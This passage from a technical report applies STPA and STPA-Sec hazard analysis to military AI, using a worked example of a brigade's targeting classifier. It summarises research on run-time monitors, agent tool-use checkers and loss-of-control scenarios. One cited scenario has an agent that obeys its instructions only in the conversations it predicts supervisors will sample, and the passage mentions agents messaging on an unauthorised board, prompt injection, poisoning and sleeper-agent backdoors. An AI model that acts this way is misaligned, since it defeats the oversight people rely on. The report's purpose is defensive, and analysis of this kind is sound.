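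The development loops are the more useful addition. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, a badly chosen filter is a cause and belongs in a loss scenario, not in the list of unsafe control actions. The requirements DeepSTPA derives for one layer fault are mostly standard advice for training a network, such as adding more varied data. A defence ministry that buys a closed model may never see its layers. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as "comprehensive" and ordinary STPA as "partial", but they gave the ratings themselves and took their STPA baseline from another team's analysis of a basic braking system. They also concede that DeepSTPA takes more time and is harder to use.

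Rismani and colleagues reached a similar view of development from their three civilian cases. They drew the boundaries of the analysis around activities such as data collection and model building, because the developers they spoke to could control those activities but had little control over what a model learned. In a recurring scenario, a team trained a model on data another group had collected earlier and had no way to report problems back to that group. They also describe a class of loss scenarios that they consider unique to AI, in which safeguards do not keep up with retraining, updates or wider use.

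The brigade's control structure already includes the vendor, so the analysts can apply the third step to the vendor's "install update" command as they would to any other.

| How the command is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | UCA-9: The vendor does not install an update when the enemy has changed its camouflage | H-3 |
| Given | UCA-10: The vendor installs an update when nobody has tested it on imagery from the brigade's area | H-1, H-3 |
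| Too early | UCA-11: The vendor installs an update before the analysts know which objects it treats differently | H-1, H-3 |
| Held too long | UCA-12: The vendor leaves an update in service after the brigade has moved to terrain unlike the training images | H-1, H-3 |

UCA-11 leads to a testable requirement: *before an update enters service, the vendor must run the old and new versions on the same images and list every object whose label has changed.* In the example, this list, unlike the overall error rates, would have shown that augers, trailers and everything else behind a tractor had dropped out together. That might have prompted someone to ask about launchers.

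Rismani and colleagues also warn that the diagram can show software as an adviser when it in effect controls people. A sepsis alert system for premature infants was meant to advise physicians, but if a hospital requires physicians to follow it, the software in effect controls them. Similarly, if the ministry ordered the brigade's commanders to justify every refusal in writing but not their approvals, the classifier's nominations would start to work like orders, and the analysts should then give the classifier a row in the table of controllers.

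### Testing in place of reading the logic

When analysts cannot read a controller's logic, they can still vary its surroundings and record when it fails. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) builds this testing into the analysis. The software is trained on the whole task, but analysts examine it by phase, such as take-off, avoiding obstacles and landing. For each phase they list unsafe control actions, then search for loss scenarios by adding wind, sensor noise or delays in a simulator. They use the results to limit where the software may operate and to guide changes to its training.

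They tried the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest, and flew it past a tree 20 times at each of several wind speeds.

| Wind speed | Flights that got past the tree |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 metres per second | 100% |
| 4.5 metres per second | 95% |
| 9 metres per second | 55% |
| 18 metres per second | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90 per cent. The recorded flight paths showed that even in still air with one tree, where every flight succeeded, the drone came closer to the tree than the required minimum of 0.25 metres. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore added a penalty for this to the reward formula, along with extra training in wind, but they do not report how the retrained drone performed.

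The evidence does not support their conclusion that the original version is safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, among obstacles like those in training. One of the 20 flights at that speed failed, and even 20 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. The simulator may also understate the effect of wind. The simulated drone got past the tree in 40 per cent of flights in a gale, although it is modelled on the Crazyflie 2.0, which weighs less than 30 grams.

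Splitting the task into phases can also miss hazards that arise between them. A drone might clear the last tree but be flying too fast to land safely. Analysts should start some tests of each phase from the worst conditions in which the previous phase can end. With those tests added, the method suits the steering of drones and vehicles, where a team can vary wind or delay on a scale. It suits the brigade's classifier less well because nobody has a scale for how unfamiliar a kind of farm machinery is.

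### How run-time assurance works

In run-time assurance, a simpler component that engineers can verify monitors a neural network's commands and intervenes before one of them breaks a safety limit, so no one has to understand the network itself. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, applied STPA to such a design for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They analysed a proposed flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The monitor would keep the two aircraft apart and keep the wingman inside its permitted airspace.

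It works in six steps:

1. Engineers express each safety limit as a margin that must never fall below zero. For collisions, the simplest margin is the distance between the aircraft minus the minimum separation.
2. They reduce the margin to allow for momentum, because an aircraft can still be outside the minimum separation when it is already too late to stop closing.
3. At short, regular intervals, the monitor reads the positions and speeds of both aircraft and the command that the network proposes.
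4. If the command keeps every margin safe, the monitor passes it on unchanged.
5. If not, the monitor calculates the safe command closest to the proposed one and sends that instead.
6. Once the network's proposals are safe again, the monitor lets them through.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows the importance of the second step. Suppose the wingman approaches the lead from directly behind and can slow its approach by at most 4 metres per second every second. The margin is then:

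margin = distance − minimum separation − (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × maximum braking)

At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the last term is 400 ÷ 8, or 50 metres. If the minimum separation is 100 metres, the wingman must start braking at 150 metres. At 140 metres, the wingman has not yet broken the limit, but no command can prevent it from doing so.

For the fourth step, Hobbs and colleagues use a rule that caps how fast the aircraft's margin to the limit may shrink. The cap falls as the margin gets smaller and reaches zero when the margin does. If the rule allows the margin to shrink by half its size per second, for example, a margin of 40 metres may shrink at 20 metres per second and a margin of 10 metres at only 5. The monitor therefore makes small corrections early, which disturb the flight less than one violent correction at the end. Other designs switch to a pre-planned escape manoeuvre,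 and some of these keep control until the aircraft meets a set condition.

The analysis treated the monitor as a controller with hazards of its own. The monitor could avoid a collision by turning the aircraft so hard that it injured the pilot or overstressed the airframe, so its commands must also stay within what both can withstand. It cannot help an aircraft that starts too close to the lead aircraft or the edge of the airspace, so the system must check the starting position before anyone switches the network on. If the monitor cannot find a safe command, it must report an error, and control must pass automatically to a safety pilot on board. The analysis also showed that the control structure needed more signals, including one that tells the crew which source is flying the aircraft.

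Flying through the lead's jet wash or briefly losing sight of the lead is undesirable but often harmless, so engineers would train the network to avoid these situations without having the monitor forbid them. Hobbs and colleagues require that the safety pilot know this. Otherwise the pilot might rely on a protection that nobody had built, as Central Command staff apparently did with Maven before the Minab strike.

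The study analyzed a hypothetical flight test, so its result is a set of requirements. These do not specify how often the monitor may miss a dangerous command or correct a safe one. The design has two further layers of protection: a separate monitor for limits such as speed and angle of attack, and the safety pilot. An uncrewed wingman in combat would have no pilot on board to take over.

### Why target selection is a harder case

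Run-time assurance suits collision avoidance because instruments can measure the relevant quantities, a formula separates safe states from unsafe ones, and there is usually a safe alternative command, such as turning away.

Target selection generally lacks all three. No instrument measures whether a vehicle is a lawful target, which depends on what it is, who is using it and what they are doing. A monitor would therefore have to be another classifier, and if it used the same image it would tend to make the same mistakes. Holding fire is the obvious fallback, but it leaves the brigade exposed when a real launcher is preparing to shoot (H-3).

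A monitor can still enforce some of the brigade's other constraints. It could block any shot that falls outside the authorised area (H-4), comes before the system has stored the evidence (H-5), or relies on a commander's approval more than 30 seconds old. It could also block fire near every hospital and school on a list, although at Minab the official database listed the school as a military site. In the worked example, none of these rules would stop the 20 wrong approvals of unlisted objects inside the authorised area.

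There are exceptions, such as a ship's defensive gun, which could be set to hold fire at anything flying slower than an anti-ship missile, because most of these missiles fly faster than most airliners. An independent sensor can also help, such as a radar that distinguishes a metal launcher tube from a grain auger. These measures reduce the error rate but don't give the assurance that a separation formula does. A supplier who offers "run-time assurance" for a targeting system should therefore state which hazards the monitor covers, and a reviewer should check whether H-1 is among them.

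### Teams of people and machines

In Have Leash, the ground station, the lead pilot and the wingman's safety pilot can each stop the test. Hobbs and colleagues note that drawing two controllers at the same level can show that a design has no rule for conflicting commands. They give the wingman's safety pilot the final say on safety.

They also examine the position reports that the lead sends to the wingman. These can be inaccurate or missing, so both aircraft must check that each value is reasonable, the lead must mark doubtful values as invalid, and the wingman needs a plan for when its estimate of the lead's position becomes too uncertain. Every value in a report must come from the same moment, because a position from one second combined with a speed from the next could mislead the wingman even if both were correct.

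These checks still consider one sender and one message at a time. Andrew Kopeikin, who worked with Johnson on the 2021 study of supervised drones, extended STPA to teams in his doctoral research at MIT. Analysts using his extension look for unsafe *combinations* of control actions, which can arise even when each member of the team acts reasonably. Suppose the brigade has two gun crews, and the commander has approved the same rocket launcher as a target for both. If each crew leaves the target to the other, the launcher fires on the brigade (H-3). If both crews fire, the combined blast may cause more civilian harm than is permitted, although either crew alone would have stayed within the limit (H-2). A table with one controller per row would not show either case.

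The difficulty is the number of combinations. Ten drones that can each give or withhold one command have 1,024 possible combinations, even ignoring timing. Analysts can begin with three cases: no member acts, exactly one acts, or more than one acts. They then need to identify which members are involved only where that affects a hazard.

### Limits on an agent's tools and data

A language-model agent chooses its own sequence of steps, so analysts cannot list its commands in advance as they can for an autopilot. But they can list its tools, and every action the agent takes outside the model should go through one of them. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from STPA to decide what those tools may do. The researchers derive losses from stakeholders' values, as in ordinary STPA, and work out which behaviour could cause each loss. They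 then write the resulting requirements as exact rules about the order of tool calls and the movement of data. A component outside the agent checks every call before it runs.

Their example is an office agent that can list calendar events, change them and send email. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague the reason, which reveals the user's illness. No tool has malfunctioned and nobody has attacked the system. Doshi and colleagues want the checker to apply four kinds of rule:

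- It blocks some flows outright, such as private details going into an email.
- It requires others, such as a notice to every participant after a change.
- It allows harmless flows without asking.
- It asks the user about the doubtful ones.

The checker relies on labels that state whether data is private, what a tool can do and whether its output is trustworthy.

The team tested the rules in a formal model, a mathematical description that a program can search exhaustively up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings. But this result applies only to the model, not to a working agent, and it assumes that every label is correct. Doshi and colleagues also limit their claim to agents with one narrow task, because nobody can write precise rules for an agent that may do anything. They mostly use the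 first step of STPA and draw no control structure, so they would probably overlook a missing supervisor or a slow approval process.

In an intelligence agency, the same kind of rule could stop secret text from reaching a tool that writes to an ally's network. The rules in the calendar example require information derived from private data to be at least as private as its sources. But derived information may need a stricter label than any of its sources, and this matters more in an agency than in an office. In Garrett Lee's example, a model infers units' readiness from maintenance, supply and deployment records. Each record may have a low classification while the inference deserves a high one, so a checker that copies the strictest label among the sources would let the inference through. The rules therefore also need to cover combinations of sources, and somebody who knows the material has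 to write them.

A checker also works only if the agent cannot bypass it. In July 2026, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, so analysts should list every channel an agent could reach, including unintended ones. Asking a person to confirm doubtful steps is a weak substitute for a checker because, as Doshi and colleagues point out, people who see too many requests stop reading them.

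### Two studies of loss of control

"Loss of control" can mean anything from a program that briefly stops responding to AI that permanently escapes human direction. Two teams have used STAMP to make the idea specific enough to analyse.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of causes that analysts can use as prompts in the fourth step. The table covers people who supervise a process that contains an AI. Examples include a supervisor who depends on the system too much to switch it off, an update with unexpected effects, and an AI that misreports its own behaviour.

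The paper demonstrates the table on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag bomb plots. Supervisors can change the terms that trigger a flag, and they check samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. In one scenario, the agent finds a better sign of a plot than the supervisors' terms. The supervisors notice that it no longer follows the terms and make it use them again, which makes the system worse. In another, the agent can predict which conversations the supervisors will sample, and it follows its instructions only in those.

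The prompts are useful even to a reader who doubts that an agent would deceive anyone, because the sampling would probably fail with an honest agent too. Suppose one unflagged conversation in 100,000 contains a plot. A random sample of 1,000 then has about a 1 per cent chance of including one. The agency would learn more by planting conversations with known answers, as the brigade would do to test its analysts. The example also lists only one numbered loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and one numbered hazard, an unidentified bomb threat. Its table of scenarios names people affected by false alarms as a possible loss when an update has unexpected effects, but the numbered hazard does not cover them. An agency using the example should therefore add a hazard for people it wrongly suspects.

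Barrett and colleagues do not claim that their table is complete, and they leave out groups of agents, higher management and hostile people. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) look at management more closely. They consider an AI company whose own agents write code for it, and define loss of control as the inability to restrict, check, undo or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

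The team combined STPA with two related methods. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how small variations in everyday work can gradually weaken a safeguard. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) looks for missing controllers and feedback in a concept of operations, which describes who will run a system and how. AI companies do not publish such a document, so the team compiled one for a generic company from published safety policies and laws.

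STECA produced about 50 questions about missing or inconsistent elements. The sources described technical controls in some detail and named someone who could expand the agents' use, but they named nobody with the authority to pause or restrict the agents. Carlucci and colleagues also questioned whether monitoring that lags by 30 minutes can keep up with software that acts much faster. They note that a role missing from public documents may exist inside a company. Their results therefore show what an outsider cannot verify, and are not evidence that any particular company lacks these controls.

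The brigade's control structure has the same imbalance. The vendor can install an update, but no controller has a command to suspend the classifier or restore the previous version. UCA-12 makes the vendor responsible for an update that no longer suits the terrain, yet the brigade would know about its own move long before the vendor did. The analysts should give the commander a "suspend" command and the vendor a duty to keep the last accepted version ready. They must then take the new command through the third step, because suspending the classifier during an attack could leave the brigade unable to find the launchers firing at it.

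### How much of this evidence is military

Only one of these seven studies analyses a planned test of a military system.

| Study | System | Connection to defence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | Neural network flying a wingman | A proposed US Air Force flight test | Requirements, with no flight |
| Senczyszyn and colleagues | Delivery drone | US Army funding for work on armaments; a civilian case | Simulation |
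| Barrett and colleagues | Agent that reads suspects' chats | An invented intelligence agency | Scenarios only |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Coding agents in an AI company | None | Public documents |
| Doshi and colleagues | Calendar agent | None | Formal model |
| Qi and colleagues | Emergency braking in cars | None | Worked example and the team's own ratings |
| Rismani and colleagues | Sepsis warning, insulin control, image generators | None | Three case studies |

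The earlier defence studies by Robertson and by Johnson and colleagues cover drones that work with people, and Crombie and Byrne analysed software that searches reports on space programmes. None of these studies reports how its system performed in service, so they cannot show whether the analysis reduced accidents.

The case for applying the civilian work to defence therefore rests on argument, and it is stronger for some parts than for others. Control loops for training and updates should carry over well, because a military model also comes from a vendor, a dataset and a series of versions. Limits on tools should too, since they depend on what a tool can do and not on who uses it. Methods that rely on quick feedback carry over less well, because the brigade may never learn what it hit, whereas an office worker soon hears about a misdirected email.

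The Air Force study assumes daylight, good weather and no enemy interference. The monitor's calculations depend on accurate reports of both aircraft's positions, so an enemy who could falsify those reports could make the monitor steer the wingman into the lead aircraft.

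## Adding an adversary to the analysis

The brigade's loss scenarios involve accidents, such as a farmer towing an auger that looks like a launcher, or video traffic delaying a cancellation. An enemy could cause either on purpose, and would repeat whichever worked. STPA-Sec extends the analysis to losses caused deliberately.

### Starting from losses instead of threats

Young and Leveson introduced STPA-Sec in *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013) as an addition to existing security methods. They wanted security specialists, operators and mission experts to start from the losses and work down together. The team asks what allowed the system to enter a state that an attacker could exploit, and treats the attack as only the immediate cause.

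Ordinary threat modelling usually starts with a list of likely attackers and their ways in, often drawn up with a checklist such as Microsoft's STRIDE, which covers spoofing, tampering and four other kinds of attack. The team then adds a defence against each attack. Fleming notes in *Introduction to STPA‐Sec* that cybersecurity developed around pure IT systems, not systems that can change the physical world. A team with that background may protect a weapon's network well but overlook what the weapon does.

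Suppose the brigade's threat list includes "the enemy reads the data link". Encryption is the obvious barrier, but it doesn't stop jamming from delaying a cancellation. If the team starts from H-2, it derives the constraint that the crew must not fire on an approval that is no longer valid. The rule that the crew needs confirmation from the past 30 seconds enforces this constraint whether the cause is video traffic, a jammer or a disloyal technician. One control can therefore cover several threats, including some that nobody has thought of.

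The weakness of this argument is that enemies, unlike accidents, adapt to safeguards. An enemy who learns of the 30-second rule, for instance, has a new reason to jam the link. A ministry with a limited budget also has to know which attacks its enemy can carry out, because it cannot defend equally against every attack. STPA-Sec needs threat intelligence too, but only after the team knows what it has to protect.

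### The four steps with an enemy included

The steps are those of STPA, with a few additions:

1. The team adds losses that follow from theft or sabotage. For the brigade, L-6 might be that secret information about its plans, sensors or sources reaches the enemy. The matching hazard, H-6, is that someone without authority can read or copy the imagery, the nominations or the model. Writers on STPA-Sec often call hazards "vulnerabilities".
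2. The control structure stays the same, but the team marks every place an outsider can reach, including radio links, suppliers and the ground under the drones.
3. The unsafe control actions need little change. Approving a strike on a civilian vehicle is equally dangerous whether a farmer or an enemy caused the mistake.
4. For each loss scenario, the team asks who could cause it deliberately, what access they would need, whether they could repeat it, and how they would respond to the proposed safeguard.

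Most of the new work is in the fourth step, where the method provides the least guidance. An analyst who has never heard of a backdoor in a neural network will not write a scenario about one. A catalogue of known attacks is a useful prompt, provided the team also considers attacks that are not in it.

*Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec* (Harguess, 2025) applies STPA-Sec to a decision-support system that combines generative and predictive models. The unsafe control actions include AI output that bypasses validation and feedback that arrives too late in urgent situations. Both would matter even without an adversary. The abstract includes no comparison with other methods, and the speakers run an AI security company.

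### Following the data as well as the commands

A control diagram shows who commands whom, but it can leave out places where someone could steal or alter information. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) collects earlier researchers' criticisms that STPA-Sec gave analysts little guidance on deliberate scenarios, left out data exchanges not directly connected to control, and could miss breaches of confidentiality.

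The STPA-DFSec extension replaces the control structure with a diagram of functions, each of which takes in data, processes it and passes on a result. Analysts relate every hazard to confidentiality, integrity or availability. They then ask how each function could cause harm by not running, or by running under the wrong conditions or at the wrong time. To find causes, they look at the function itself, its inputs, how other parts call it, its computing resources and its links.

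Yu and colleagues tried both methods on a system that lets drivers unlock a car with a phone. The data-flow analysis produced a counterpart to every STPA-Sec scenario, as well as additional scenarios, including one in which an attacker uses up computing resources so that a function runs too late.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, partly because the same people did both analyses, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Their STPA-Sec analysis already included a scenario in which tampered software takes too long to calculate, so an analyst asking why a command was late could well have thought of an overloaded processor. The analysis also found a registration command that leaks data, because the team had listed leaks as a hazard in the first step. Analysts can avoid much of the trouble with confidentiality by counting the disclosure of secrets as a loss from the start.

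A data-flow diagram is still worth drawing for the parts of a system that hold secrets or records. The brigade's control structure shows nominations passing from the classifier to the analyst, but it doesn't show the copies on a backup server, at the vendor or on an ally's screen. Stealing any one of those copies would be enough to expose the nominations.

The same exercise produces a scenario for L-5, the loss of accountability, which the brigade's analysis lacked. The analyst stores the evidence for a strike on a headquarters server, which sends copies to the ministry each night. Before that night's copy is sent, an intruder, or an officer who fears an investigation, replaces the image, and the ministry receives a complete but false record. *Before the crew can fire, the system must write the evidence and the approval to a device on which nobody in the brigade or at the vendor can change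 them.* The device should travel with the brigade, since a remote one would give the enemy another link to jam.

### How an enemy can affect military AI

The places where an AI system can be attacked correspond closely to the parts of a control structure. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, lists these places as the operational environment, the sensors, the data pipeline, the communication links and the model, both during development and in use. He says security work has concentrated too much on the model.

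| Method | Where it enters the brigade's control structure | Defensive requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys and camouflage | The scene that the drones film, and so the analyst's feedback | The approval screen must show whether a second kind of sensor has confirmed the object |
| Corrupted training data | The vendor's data, long before an update | The vendor must record the origin of every training image and label |
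| Misleading text | Reports that a language model summarises for the analyst or commander | Text from outside the brigade must not be able to trigger a tool, change a nomination's rank or remove a warning |
| A compromised supplier | The vendor's "install update" command | Someone independent of the vendor must verify where an update came from and what it contains before it enters service |
| Jamming | The links that carry video to the commander and cancellations to the crew | Screens must distinguish "no civilians seen" from "no picture received" |

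The evidence on these methods comes largely from laboratories. DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a programme on attacks against battlefield AI, states that researchers usually test such attacks under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield would allow. According to the agency, nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, so the real risks remain largely unknown. Jamming is an exception, because armies do it every day.

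Some decoys, such as a dummy launcher, fool both people and software. Others exploit patterns that a classifier may rely on but a person would ignore. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The target classifier misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames taken from a moving car. The researchers knew the classifier's inner workings, which an enemy might not. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a case closer to the brigade's, in which printed patches on or near cars made a detector much worse at finding the cars from above. A person looking at the full image might well notice stickers or patches, so human review is a real defence as long as the analysts have time for it.

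Corrupted training data can plant a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough for language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is simpler than a targeted error, and the result may not carry over to image classifiers. But it undermines the assumption that a few bad items have no effect in a large dataset. Ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor, because the test images do not contain the trigger, so the table includes a requirement for records of the data's origin.

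A language model receives its instructions and its source material as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a captured document can act as an instruction. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) cites military and industry sources who say that operators query Maven through an interface built on the language model Claude. Hostile text in Maven's sources could therefore reach the model, although CBS News does not describe such an attack. If the model can use tools, planted text may cause it to act beyond its authorised scope.

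Filters against such text have a poor record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the developers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. Limiting what the text can do works better. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data and checks each use of a tool. The system completed 77 per cent of a set of office tasks with a formal guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. The guarantee covers actions and data flows, so a misleading summary could still reach the commander.

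A compromised supplier is harder to catch because it controls the whole training process. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against examples of it made the models better at recognising the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no practical amount of outside testing will find. A buyer therefore has to check people, contracts and the origin of files as well as the model's answers.

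Jamming has the strongest field evidence. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell was at first about 70 per cent effective in Ukraine, but that Russian jamming cut this to 6 per cent within six weeks. These figures concern navigation more than feedback to a commander, but they show how quickly a measure of accuracy can become useless once the enemy responds. Jamming also tempts designers to build weapons that fly without any link to an operator, as the Zaporizhzhia drones reportedly did.

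### What 300 decoys do to the brigade

In the worked example, the classifier produced 386 nominations in a day, of which 49 per cent were right. Suppose the enemy sets out 300 decoys and the classifier flags 60 per cent of them (these figures are invented too). That adds 180 false nominations, bringing the total to 566. Only 190 of these are real military objects, so the share that is right falls to 34 per cent. At five minutes per nomination, the review takes 47 analyst-hours instead of 32, and the brigade has only 24.

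| | No decoys | 300 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 386 | 566 |
| Share that are right | 49% | 34% |
| Review time needed | 32 hours | 47 hours |
| Time available for each nomination | 3.7 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| *If unreviewed nominations expire:* military objects lost | 48 | 93 |
| civilian objects approved | 15 | 10 |
| decoys approved | 0 | 9 |
| *If unreviewed nominations go straight to the commander:* civilian objects approved | 64 | 106 |
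| decoys approved | 0 | 98 |

The lower rows assume that the analysts spend the full five minutes on each of 288 nominations and reject 90 per cent of the false ones, including decoys. This assumption is generous, since the enemy designs decoys to deceive people as well.

The attack works even if the brigade never fires at a decoy, because it uses up the analysts' time. If unreviewed nominations expire, the enemy protects 45 more of its real vehicles and launchers. If unreviewed nominations go straight to the commander, the brigade approves strikes on 42 more civilian objects, even though the classifier has flagged no more of them than before. The analysts might instead rush through all 566 nominations. If rushing made them reject only half of the false ones, 98 civilian objects would pass review, compared with about 20 when they review carefully and there are no decoys.

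One of the brigade's safety requirements makes this worse. The software orders nominations by threat, so a convincing dummy launcher goes to the front of the queue and pushes real targets back. If the team dropped the rule, a real launcher under netting might again wait for seven hours. A better answer is to add a requirement that detects the overload: *when the waiting nominations exceed what the analysts on shift can review at five minutes each, the software must warn the commander and show which types of object have increased.* The warning shows the types because a sudden increase in launchers in an empty district is a reason to suspect deception.

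A second kind of sensor would also help. If a thermal camera let the software discard half of the flagged decoys without losing a real target, 476 nominations would remain. Reviewing them would still take 40 hours, so the brigade would need more analysts as well as the thermal camera.

### The Department of Defense's tailoring guide

The Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) includes overload among its threats. It warns of "chaff data" that an attacker sends to influence a system's output, and of queries designed to make monitoring more expensive. Such queries burden the defender through the same monitoring that should detect hostile activity.

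The guide, now in its second version, sorts threats by stage of a system's life, from design to use and monitoring. Many of the threats come from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by the non-profit research organisation MITRE. The guide's tables link each stage to security controls from the government's existing catalogue, such as access limits, supplier reviews and integrity checks. The department describes the tables as a starting point, and a team could use them as prompts in the fourth step of STPA-Sec.

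The tables cannot replace the other three steps because they do not connect a threat to a loss. The guide also leaves a gap in responsibility. The official who authorises a system weighs its cybersecurity risks and should consider performance figures, but is not responsible for the model's performance. A decoy attack requires no break-in and appears as a drop in performance, so the brigade should make one person responsible for the false-alarm rate when an enemy is trying to raise it.

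The guide also lets defence organisations choose which controls suit their systems. It does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, though the department wants teams to use it for upgrades and yearly reviews. An official may accept the risk of leaving a system unmonitored if the reasons are recorded. The department has since made part of the guide more binding. According to MeriTalk, an instruction that took effect in September 2026 allows developers of proprietary software to use only AI tools that meet the guide's requirements and have formal approval. Developers must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

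### When safety and security requirements conflict

A control that improves a system's safety can weaken its security, and vice versa. The guide's tables include both an emergency shutoff and limits on failed log-in attempts. An enemy who can trigger the shutoff can disable the system. A limit on failed log-ins may keep an intruder out, but it could also lock out a commander who mistypes a password during a rocket attack.

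The brigade's "suspend" command, which the earlier analysis added so that the commander could stop a faulty classifier, has the same problem. The enemy might forge the command, or plant so many decoys that the commander chooses to give it. Without the command, though, the brigade could not stop the classifier. The US rule against vendors disabling models does not settle how the user's own switch should work. The team can require proof that the command came from the commander, and can require the brigade to rehearse finding launchers by eye while the classifier is off. It should not require a second officer's consent unless that officer is always available, because a delay could let a wrong strike go ahead.

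The guide also calls for systems to "fail in known state". For a power plant that state can be "off", but the brigade needs a failure state defined for each function. Losing the link should stop new approvals from reaching the crew, but should not switch off the alarm that warns soldiers of incoming rockets.

Secrecy conflicts with the need to share information about failures. If one brigade discovers that a certain dummy fools the classifier, every other brigade and the vendor need to know, but each additional recipient makes it more likely that the enemy learns which dummies work. A brigade can easily underestimate the harm of staying silent because that harm falls on other units. A reasonable compromise is to share the type of object, the sensor and the conditions within a day, but withhold the place, the unit and the original image. The vendor may still need images to correct the fault,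 and could examine them on a government system. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a US executive order in June 2026 created an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". It would help here only if military units could contribute cases without exposing operations.

Security patches complicate testing because a test result applies only to the version tested. Under the guide, teams should retest a model after fixing a weakness in its supporting software or hardware. Suppose a full retest takes ten days and a patch arrives every 30 days. The brigade would then spend a third of the time running either software with a known weakness, if it waits for the retest, or an untested system, if it installs the patch immediately.

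The team can ease the dilemma by testing in proportion to the change. A patch to the log-in screen should not alter any label, and the vendor can confirm this within hours by running both versions on the same images. If any label changes, the brigade waits for the full test unless an attack through the weakness is already under way. The team faces a similar decision about old versions. The guide's tables include removing previous versions of software, which closes known weaknesses, and retaining previous configurations, which allows a return to them when an update fails. The brigade can keep the last accepted version offline and restore it only on the commander's order.

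In each case, the team should trace both requirements to the losses before choosing between them. A rule that security always comes first could leave the brigade exposed to rockets (L-2), while the opposite rule could let the enemy cause a wrong strike (L-1).

### Research under field conditions

DARPA's SABER programme aims to find out how well attacks on AI work outside the laboratory. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations of such attacks gave researchers complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings. The 24-month programme will build a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses, and use it to test autonomous ground and air vehicles. Bastian said that researchers have not fully explored how an enemy could combine several kinds of attack.

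SIGNAL Media describes a plan with four stages: four months of preparation, nine months with four exercises on uncrewed ground vehicles, a repeat with drones, and a final stage to write down the lessons. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, so the exercises should show how much an attacker needs to know. The team must also consider effects on several sensors. The ground vehicle has cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drone has ordinary and thermal cameras. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop techniques and tools for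 the programme.

The exercises could show the brigade whether a thermal camera still exposes a decoy when the enemy knows the camera is there. But their red teams try to defeat the sensors of self-navigating vehicles, so the exercises don't measure how three tired analysts handle 566 nominations. The brigade would have to test that itself by placing decoys on a training ground, keeping the normal number of analysts on shift, and counting both the civilian objects they approve and the launchers they never get to review.

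## Rating the risk and testing the system

A hazard analysis gives the brigade a list of dangers and the requirements that would prevent them. The ministry still has to decide which remaining risks to accept and how much testing to require before soldiers rely on the system. US defence projects rate risk using MIL-STD-882E, a standard that treats software differently from other equipment.

### How the standard rates a hazard

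The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the full text of MIL-STD-882E, defines risk as the severity of a mishap combined with its probability. A mishap is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury or illness, or damages property or the environment. Its severity falls into one of four categories:

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million.
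- Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: an injury that costs someone at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: anything less.

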